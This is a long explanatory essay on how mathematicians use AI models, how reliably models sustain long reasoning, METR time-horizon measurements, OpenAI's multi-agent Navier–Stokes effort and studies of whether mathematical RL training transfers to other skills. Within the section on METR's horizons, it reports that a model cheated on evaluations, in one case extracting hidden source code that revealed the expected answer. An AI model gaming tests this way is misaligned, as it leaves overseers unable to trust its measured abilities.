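Gowers has tried models on the part of research where Tao had found them least useful, and in August he had little success. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of medallists' views, he proposes that the model should supply broad knowledge and many possible directions, while a person decides which to abandon. This fits his view that GPT-5.6 Pro lacked judgment, but it is a proposal about how to work with the models of that time. Gowers clearly experiments with models, but that doesn't mean he relies on them every day.

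Tsimerman has said that he uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the output himself, as Jiang and colleagues report. That routine work could be substantial. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how he and Arul Shankar spent several months working through dense calculations for a paper they posted in August 2025. A model that reliably shortened such work would help him considerably, even if it produced no original ideas.

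On 23 July 2026, the day he received the medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto, but Tsimerman said, "I'm going on leave, but I'm not leaving", in an interview quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). By 11 August he was discussing the future of mathematics on a panel with Bubeck, and OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026) lists him as a member of its research staff. His remarks about the models since the announcement are subject to the same conflict of interest as Bubeck's.

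He makes much bolder claims about the future than about his own use of AI. He told Quanta Magazine that he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that the careers they would train for may not exist. In a post on X in May, he imagined an oracle that could settle mathematical statements but not make definitions, and a mathematician who immediately asks it a thousand questions. He could be right about all of these forecasts without using a model much today.

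He also now spends less time on classical mathematics, and he wants mathematicians to help prove that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways.

### Lighter users and Venkatesh's concern

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, is the best example of a medallist who got little from AI and then changed his mind. In an interview published in December 2025, he said AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. According to Jiang and colleagues, he reported in August 2026 that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. He also warned that if AI settles conjectures quickly, mathematicians may miss out on the failed attempts and tool-building that teach them their craft.

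Other medallists' remarks are harder to interpret. In a July interview, Deng talked about proving lemmas with AI, but it is unclear whether he was describing his own habits. Martin Hairer, a 2014 medallist, has published advice on writing mathematics with AI. He recommends that authors try to break their own arguments, trace their sources, rewrite the text in their own words and disclose any help that affected the mathematics. He evidently expects colleagues to use models, but we can't tell from this advice how often he uses them himself.

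Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, who won the medal in 2018, worries that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. "There are valuable things in our culture which we should try to keep," he told Quanta Magazine. Someone who reads a finished proof can learn that a theorem is true and why, but someone who has spent months looking for one also knows which other approaches fail and may have noticed better questions.

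Tao makes a similar point in his conversation with Chen by comparing research to a hike to a waterfall. An AI helicopter could drop you at the waterfall to get your photograph, but you would miss the wildlife, the other hikers and the glimpse of an even nicer place to visit someday.

This is a serious objection to having a model solve your main problem, but a much weaker one to the uses Tao described in March, because he learns little by working through a lemma he already knows how to prove. However, the boundary between routine lemmas and the main problem can shift. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes an anonymous young mathematician who admits to using AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like" and worries that it could probably solve entire research problems.

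Venkatesh agrees with Tao that AI's effect will be significant, and gave him feedback on early versions of the congress lecture. He and four coauthors have called for transparent reporting of AI use and for tools that the mathematical community owns.

### How common is it among mathematicians?

Medallists are unusual users because they can spot a wrong argument quickly and AI companies are keen to work with them. The disclosures that Jin and colleagues counted cover mathematicians more broadly. The table shows the share of all mathematics papers that disclosed each kind of use, calculated from their figures. A paper can appear in several rows.

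| Disclosed use of AI | April 2026 | 1–20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 5.5% | 24.1% |
| Language and formatting | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| Code and computation | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Constructing proofs | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Formalization and verification | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Literature and references | 0.5% | 4.3% |

These figures are almost certainly too low. In March Tao said mathematicians used AI literature search all the time, yet only 26 of April's 5,097 papers disclosed it. Authors don't usually credit a search engine, and many may see no reason to mention a chatbot that found a reference. An LLM also did the sorting, and Jin and colleagues were still checking a sample by hand when they published.

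Some of the growth may come from greater openness. In June, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, urged authors to disclose their use of AI tools. But disclosed AI help with proofs grew almost sevenfold between April and August, and the models improved greatly in those months, so use itself probably rose sharply too.

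Surveys can pick up uses that never appear in a paper. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, of MIT's mathematics department, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% answered a question about which tasks they use AI for, and most of those who skipped it use AI very little. Of the 181 who explained how they pay for a subscription, 62% pay at least part of it themselves and 12% have free access from an AI lab.

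Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through departmental email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. It also covers only young researchers, who may have different habits from professors. Still, at least some use of AI seems normal among them. Many are uneasy about where this is heading, and 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

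In April, Bubeck's claim was certainly true of Tao and, to a modest extent, of Duminil-Copin, who was already using AI for writing. It may also have been true of other medallists who had not said so publicly. Gómez-Serrano, who is not a medallist, estimated that month that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI, so a serious researcher could well be a heavy user. But medallists had mostly described getting help with searching, coding, writing and routine proofs.

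The claim is easier to defend in December. Tsimerman has reported using AI for routine work, Gowers has tested it on his own research, and Duminil-Copin has come to rate it above himself at some tasks. These accounts date from August or earlier, before OpenAI's October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so medallists probably use the models more now. But only a few of the several dozen living winners have volunteered such accounts, and none of them has described depending on a model every day for the main ideas in their research.

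## How long can a model reason before a mistake ruins the result?

Medallists mostly give models short lemmas and calculations. Bubeck's hopes for mathematics as a training ground depend on long arguments, in which, he says, a single mistake destroys everything else. Simple arithmetic shows how reliable each step must be, and how much a model would gain by correcting its own mistakes.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and any error ruins the result. An argument of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries.

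The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. If each step has accuracy $p$, the chance of success falls to 50% after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete an argument ten times as long with the same chance of success.

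Self-correction works in the same way. If the model catches 95% of its errors and redoes those steps correctly, only one step in 2,000 still contains an error. The chance of completing 1,000 steps with no remaining errors rises from almost zero to about 60%.

This calculation assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If the model also turned one correct step in 1,000 into a wrong one, the 60% would drop to about 23%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A model that misunderstands a definition may misuse it on every page and then accept those errors when it checks. This may be why Ryu got better checks from a new chat than from the one that had written the argument.

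The formula can also underestimate a model's chance of success when errors cluster, because a model that understands a problem may get every step right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

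An error is fatal only if it survives into the final proof, so the timing of checks matters a great deal. If the 1,000 steps are split into ten pieces of 100, and the model repeats each piece until it passes a reliable check, each piece takes 2.7 attempts on average. The whole argument then takes about 27 attempts at a 100-step piece. A model that checks only finished arguments needs about 23,000 attempts at all 1,000 steps. But someone has to identify the pieces first, and finding the right intermediate statements can be the hardest part of a proof.

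### Two thousand additions

Sinha and colleagues tested how models cope with length alone, using a task that needs no ideas. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

They first tested two families of open models that had to answer without thinking first. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would do roughly as well, so accuracy must have fallen from its near-perfect start as the task went on.

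To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they made every earlier total correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals they put in, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to predict text is likely to follow a page full of mistakes with another mistake. Making the models larger did not help, and telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

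Reasoning models behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This is encouraging for Bubeck, though it isn't quite the ability he describes. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the old mistakes by ignoring them. The test also gave credit for adding correctly to a wrong total, whereas in a proof the model would have to go back and fix the earlier mistake.

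The last experiment gave the models all the words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Large models without thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3, could add no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, these scores would imply that Gemini got 99.81% of its steps right and GPT-5 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step would explain an 18-fold difference in length.

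These models are more than a year old, and the latest ones would probably do much better. But the test understates how hard long reasoning is in mathematics, because a model can split a sum into parts and add them in any order, while step 900 of a proof may depend on exactly what step 3 established.

### AGI time and METR's horizons

Bubeck measures progress on a scale he calls AGI time. In two years, he says, models went from matching a high-school student who thinks for a few minutes to matching a researcher who thinks for hours or perhaps a few days. He puts the current level "roughly at days slash one week", and the next goal is weeks or months.

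Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed a stricter version in 2023. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time $t$ for each task. Bubeck's scale doesn't require any such breadth, so it measures AGI in name only. A model that could match what a mathematician does in a week but failed at most other one-hour tasks would score a week on Bubeck's scale and less than an hour on Ngo's.

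*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, proposed measuring AI by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time grows. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

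| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

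Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The recent numbers are much less precise than the early ones. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added far longer tasks.

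Cheating is another source of error. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

A 50% success rate is enough for proofs that a computer can check, because the user can discard the failures. It is much less useful for work where failures go unnoticed. If a model made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. METR has not measured horizons at 99%, which would require many more tasks.

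### Hours for whom?

METR explains that a 40-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A slow agent could run for a week on a task that takes a person an hour. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour.

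In the episode, Bubeck first describes models that mimic a researcher who thinks for days, which refers to human time. He then predicts systems that "can think for weeks", which sounds like running time.

Human time is also hard to define for open problems, the ones that matter most to Bubeck. METR takes it from people who completed the task, but nobody has completed an open problem. People can only guess, as Ryu did when he said that the Nesterov proof might have taken him a month without ChatGPT. The scale works well for exam questions and software tasks but relies on guesses for open problems, the level Bubeck says models have reached.

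### Working past fifty pages

A model's reasoning is also limited by its context window, the amount of text it can hold in a single conversation. Ryu says most mathematicians use ChatGPT within one conversation, and he puts the limit at roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper. Many papers are longer than that, and the thinking behind even a 10-page paper takes up far more space than the paper itself.

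OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets around the limit in two ways. It keeps its work in files, which can be far longer than any conversation, and reads the parts it needs. It also periodically replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Ryu compares the files to the notes of a mathematician, who thinks about a problem for a day, writes down a summary, and comes back to it the next day or the next week. After months of this, the final paper may be 30 pages long. He expects models to do mathematics in the same way.

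Summaries can both prevent and hide errors. They clear away false starts, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think before answering. But if a false lemma gets into the summary, the reasoning that would have exposed it may be gone. A long-running agent therefore has to check its results before it writes them down, or keep the full argument where it can find it again.

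### Stellar Colosseum

Google Research has built a system that organises a long proof along these lines. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe software that can direct many copies of any suitable language model through a research problem in five stages:

1. The copies propose different strategies. Each proposal has to state the lemmas it needs, where it expects the main difficulty, and a test that could refute it.
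2. A "readiness gate" decides whether any strategy is concrete enough to develop. A hard lemma may remain unproved, but its exact statement and its role in the argument must be clear. Otherwise the search for strategies goes on.
3. The system divides the chosen strategy into sections and records which sections depend on which.
4. Copies of the model work on independent sections at the same time, and a reviewer checks each one. If a section fails, the system tries it again with the review attached and leaves the finished sections alone.
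5. Several reviewers read the assembled proof as a whole, looking for problems such as a definition that changes meaning between sections. If they reject it, the system repairs the affected parts or, if the strategy itself has failed, returns to the first stage.

At difficult points in any stage, the system also generates many candidates and has other copies check each one for flaws. It then merges the candidates in rounds. For example, 128 candidates might become 64, each built from five randomly chosen candidates and the criticisms of them. On average, each original candidate is used in two or three of the new ones. Lin and colleagues chose merging over voting because a majority can share the same mistake.

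The fourth stage applies the ten-piece arithmetic, except that its reviewers are themselves language models. Lin and colleagues accept that a candidate can be wrong even when the reviewers find no flaw. With two Gemini models, the system scored 71.0% on TCS-Bench, a set of theorems from papers at leading conferences in theoretical computer science. It also solved 218 of 222 competitive programming problems when it could run its programs and see the results. It did better on the task where it could test its answers, though the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

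### The automated researcher

Bubeck doubts that researchers can make real breakthroughs by working with a model the way a professor works with a student, whether in mathematics or in a field like biology that also requires experiments. An "automated researcher" would be a model or group of models that works on its own for much longer.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort in September was a large step in this direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

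On this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, that is about 13,000 pages per agent, hundreds of times Ryu's limit for one conversation. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

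People steered the work throughout. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After about 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents found the proof, but people made several decisions that a research director would make. This went far beyond Bubeck's professor and student, but the system was not yet an automated researcher in his sense.

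OpenAI is mainly trying to automate its own field. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before the Navier–Stokes proof, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

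"Under human direction" is an important part of that definition. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks worth four to eight hours of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the follow-up report of 18 November, covers how often agents succeed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

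| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of this improvement. If agents made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would become 21%. The actual figure in the table is 35%. Length seems to matter less than the formula predicts, perhaps because agents correct some of their errors, or because success depends mainly on whether a task suits them. The kind of task certainly matters, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

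These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. On METR's tasks, the best model has about an even chance of completing work that would take a person a week, but OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less often than that on tasks of two to four hours. METR's explanation of its method accounts for much of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a researcher's request usually depends on earlier conversations and unfinished code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The two organisations also estimate human time differently, so their hours may not be equivalent.

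OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. In mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cautions that running time is a poor guide to the quality of the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

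Models are still weak at choosing what to work on. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents had written by August, and in November the company's researchers still criticised the agents' judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a test included in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

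### Weeks by 2027 and years by 2028

In April 2026 Bubeck predicted systems that can think for weeks within a year and for years within two. If he meant the time a person would need for the same work, METR's trend supports him fairly well. If the horizon is a 40-hour week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about two and a half weeks in April 2027 and about half a working year in April 2028. It would pass two working years around November 2028. So on software tasks the first prediction looks likely to come true, and the second would be a few months late. This assumes that the fastest doubling rate so far will continue for two more years, even on tasks so long that METR will struggle to find people to do them.

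In mathematics, the best results have arguably already passed both marks. Specialists had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 90 years, and the model needed less than four days. The problems behind OpenAI's October results had been open too, and the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If "thinking for weeks" means running time, though, neither is an example. The scale of the Navier–Stokes run came more from the number of agents than from its duration. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of machine time, or somewhat less if many joined late.

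The best results are also a poor guide to what a model can do reliably. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried in October, and METR's horizon requires success only half the time. A mathematician who gives such a model a hard problem should still expect it to fail, even though the solutions it finds might take an expert months.

Bubeck's boldest forecast, that models could do more or less everything human researchers do in a year or two, has less support. That two-year period ends in April 2028, a month after OpenAI's deadline for an automated AI researcher. Models' unaided success on half-day to full-day tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the deadline isn't absurd. But most of this progress is in carrying out tasks that somebody has already defined, and METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that models have much further to go in deciding which research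 is worth doing.

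## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other work?

Solving assigned problems doesn't directly exercise many other skills, such as judging which research is worth doing. In OpenAI's episode, Bubeck suggests two reasons why models that improve at mathematics may also improve at other work. Practice at mathematics may cause the other gains, or general training methods may cause both.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train one copy of a model on mathematics, a second on an equal amount of something else with checkable answers, such as logic puzzles, and a third on a mixture that contains no mathematics. They would then test every copy in a field that none of them had practised. If mathematics is special, the first copy should do clearly better than the others. If any checkable practice works about equally well, all three should improve by similar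 amounts. A fourth copy, trained only in how to lay out its answers, would show how much of the improvement has nothing to do with reasoning.

The published studies that come closest to this use small open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

### How checkable rewards train a model

Most of these studies use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It works like this:

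1. The model receives a problem whose answer is on file.
2. It writes a group of separate attempts, often 16, each with its own chain of reasoning.
3. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the stored one. A correct attempt earns 1 and any other earns 0.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
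5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text of attempts with positive scores becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.
6. The cycle repeats with new problems.

If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, so the choice of problems matters. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a weak and a strong model try each candidate problem 16 times. They removed problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times, which were too easy, and problems that the strong model never solved, which often had an incorrect reference answer.

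The check in the third step depends on the field. In mathematics, a program can usually compare the model's final answer with the reference answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases and gives a reward only if the code passes them all. Science answers are often too open-ended for exact matching, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a small language model, which can make mistakes, to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference.

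A model that catches its own mistakes will get more reward, so training may encourage self-correction even though the reward doesn't measure it. But training will equally encourage any shortcut that happens to lead to right answers.

The main alternative is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually ones that a stronger model wrote.

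### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were good at mathematics. For most of them, the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in those fields than models trained by imitation, which often lost earlier abilities.

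Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and trained copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger Qwen model and another received rewards for correct answers. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

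| Test | Subject | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
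| CoQA | Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The last column seems at first to show what Bubeck hopes for. The model practised only mathematics but improved at everything tested, including by 15 points in science and 11 in programming.

The biggest gain, in planning, is the least convincing. ACPBench consists of yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so random guessing would beat the model's original score of 10.7%. A model that scores below chance probably isn't giving its answers in the required form, and either kind of training can fix that.

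This strongly affects the study's headline measure, the Transferability Index. The index divides the average percentage improvement in other fields by the average percentage improvement in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics. But ACPBench improved by more than 500% from its very low start, so it dominates the average. Without it, the published scores give an index of about 15, which is still positive but indicates far less spillover.

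A similar problem affects other studies. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%. Imitation training alone raised it to 55%, largely because the model learned to put its answers in the format the test requires. The last ten points came with reinforcement learning and are better evidence of transfer.

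Even if every gain in the table were real, Huan and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate Bubeck's two explanations, because no copy of the model practised a different subject. The experiment does show that the training method matters. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement preserves general abilities because it changes the model less. On mathematics, reinforcement shifted the model's internal activity less than half as much as imitation did (8.5 against 19.2 on their scale). But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because on tests of everyday language the two figures were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2), even though one copy had improved on those tests and the other had got much worse.

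Reinforcement is not always enough either. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to use software tools and then tested on science and mathematics. It averaged 43.57% when trained with GRPO, but only 2.88% when trained with another method, in which the model learns from its own corrected output.

### The same problems, a different model

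In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley reused Huan and colleagues' roughly 48,000 problems to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Each model got the same practice, about 1.6 million attempts. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Part of the difference may be that Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Qwen had more easy gains left to make. Still, the same practice had opposite effects on two ordinary models, so mathematics does not always improve general reasoning.

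Two other studies found that training only on mathematics changed other skills little. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), the general reasoning and programming scores of models with 3 and 4 billion parameters held steady or rose slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved a balanced mix of skills, but that gains outside mathematics "remain limited".

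### Mathematics against other subjects

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment yet to one that would separate the two explanations. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one field (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles), then tested every copy in all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

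| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The first row does not have the largest gains outside a model's own subject, as it would if mathematics were an especially good training ground. Practice at mathematics raised science scores less than practice at knights and knaves did, and only half as much as practice at puzzles. But mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model had practised.

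The four copies began as the same model, but their first recorded mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, so a difference of a few points could be noise.

The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The copy trained on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is still below chance. Its nine-point gain may therefore come entirely from better-formatted answers rather than more skill in science. Only the copies trained on science (36.9%) and puzzles (29.2%) finished above chance.

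The order of training mattered too. A model trained on science fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test after further training on mathematics, losing about a third of its score. With mathematics first and science second, it reached 40.8%, so mathematics may help as preparation.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran a wider version with six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic, reading tables, and simulation, which means predicting what a piece of code will do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each field. Training on other fields improved the models' results in mathematics, programming and science, but helped much less with logic, tables and simulation. This is probably because the original models' training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning in almost any subject can bring out knowledge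 a model already has, but it can't easily add new knowledge.

Training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained models of the same two sizes on their full mixture of 92,000 problems and compared them with models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, scored 47.5% on the AIME, well above the mixed model's 34.9%. It also scored higher in graduate-level science, at 55.7% to 50.6%, which fits Bubeck's hope. But on zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house and owns which pet, it scored 0.5%, against the mixed model's 45.2%. The mixed model was expected to do well because it had practised these puzzles. It is surprising, though, that so much practice at careful deduction in mathematics gave Open-Reasoner-Zero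 almost no help with them.

Bubeck's reasoning suggests that harder mathematics should carry over better, because it takes longer and more careful thought. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a broad set of mathematics problems or only the harder ones. The hard set raised the model's AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but brought no general benefit outside mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, while scores on two harder tests outside mathematics changed by −0.4 and +3.5 points. The HumanEval score collapsed suddenly during training, so the drop may have more to do with instability than with the difficulty of the problems.

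Transfer also happens without any mathematics. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points on that task, and by 5 to 12 points on software projects, web search and external tools, which it hadn't practised on. These gains began within the first ten training steps, so early that the model may mostly have been learning what sort of answer to give.

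On this evidence, Bubeck's second explanation is the better one. Training with checkable rewards often improves a model's performance in other fields, but in the studies that compare subjects, training on mathematics isn't especially effective at this. Improvement is especially easy to see in mathematics because a model's scores there rise after almost any training of this kind.

### Choosing among strategies

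Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why the same training helps with some tasks and hurts with others. In their account, a model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. Reinforcement changes how often the model picks each strategy, and these preferences spread to other problems that the model treats as similar.

In the simplest version of their mathematical analysis, training removes the strategies that the practice problems reward less, keeps the rest in their original proportions, and adds no new ones. Suppose that on some new task a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and that practice at mathematics has rewarded A and B equally and never C. After training, the model uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. Assuming it carries out each strategy correctly, its success rate rises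 from 30% to 37.5% if the new task needs B, and falls from 20% to zero if the task needs C.

To see whether real models behave like this, they compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new, since a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers.

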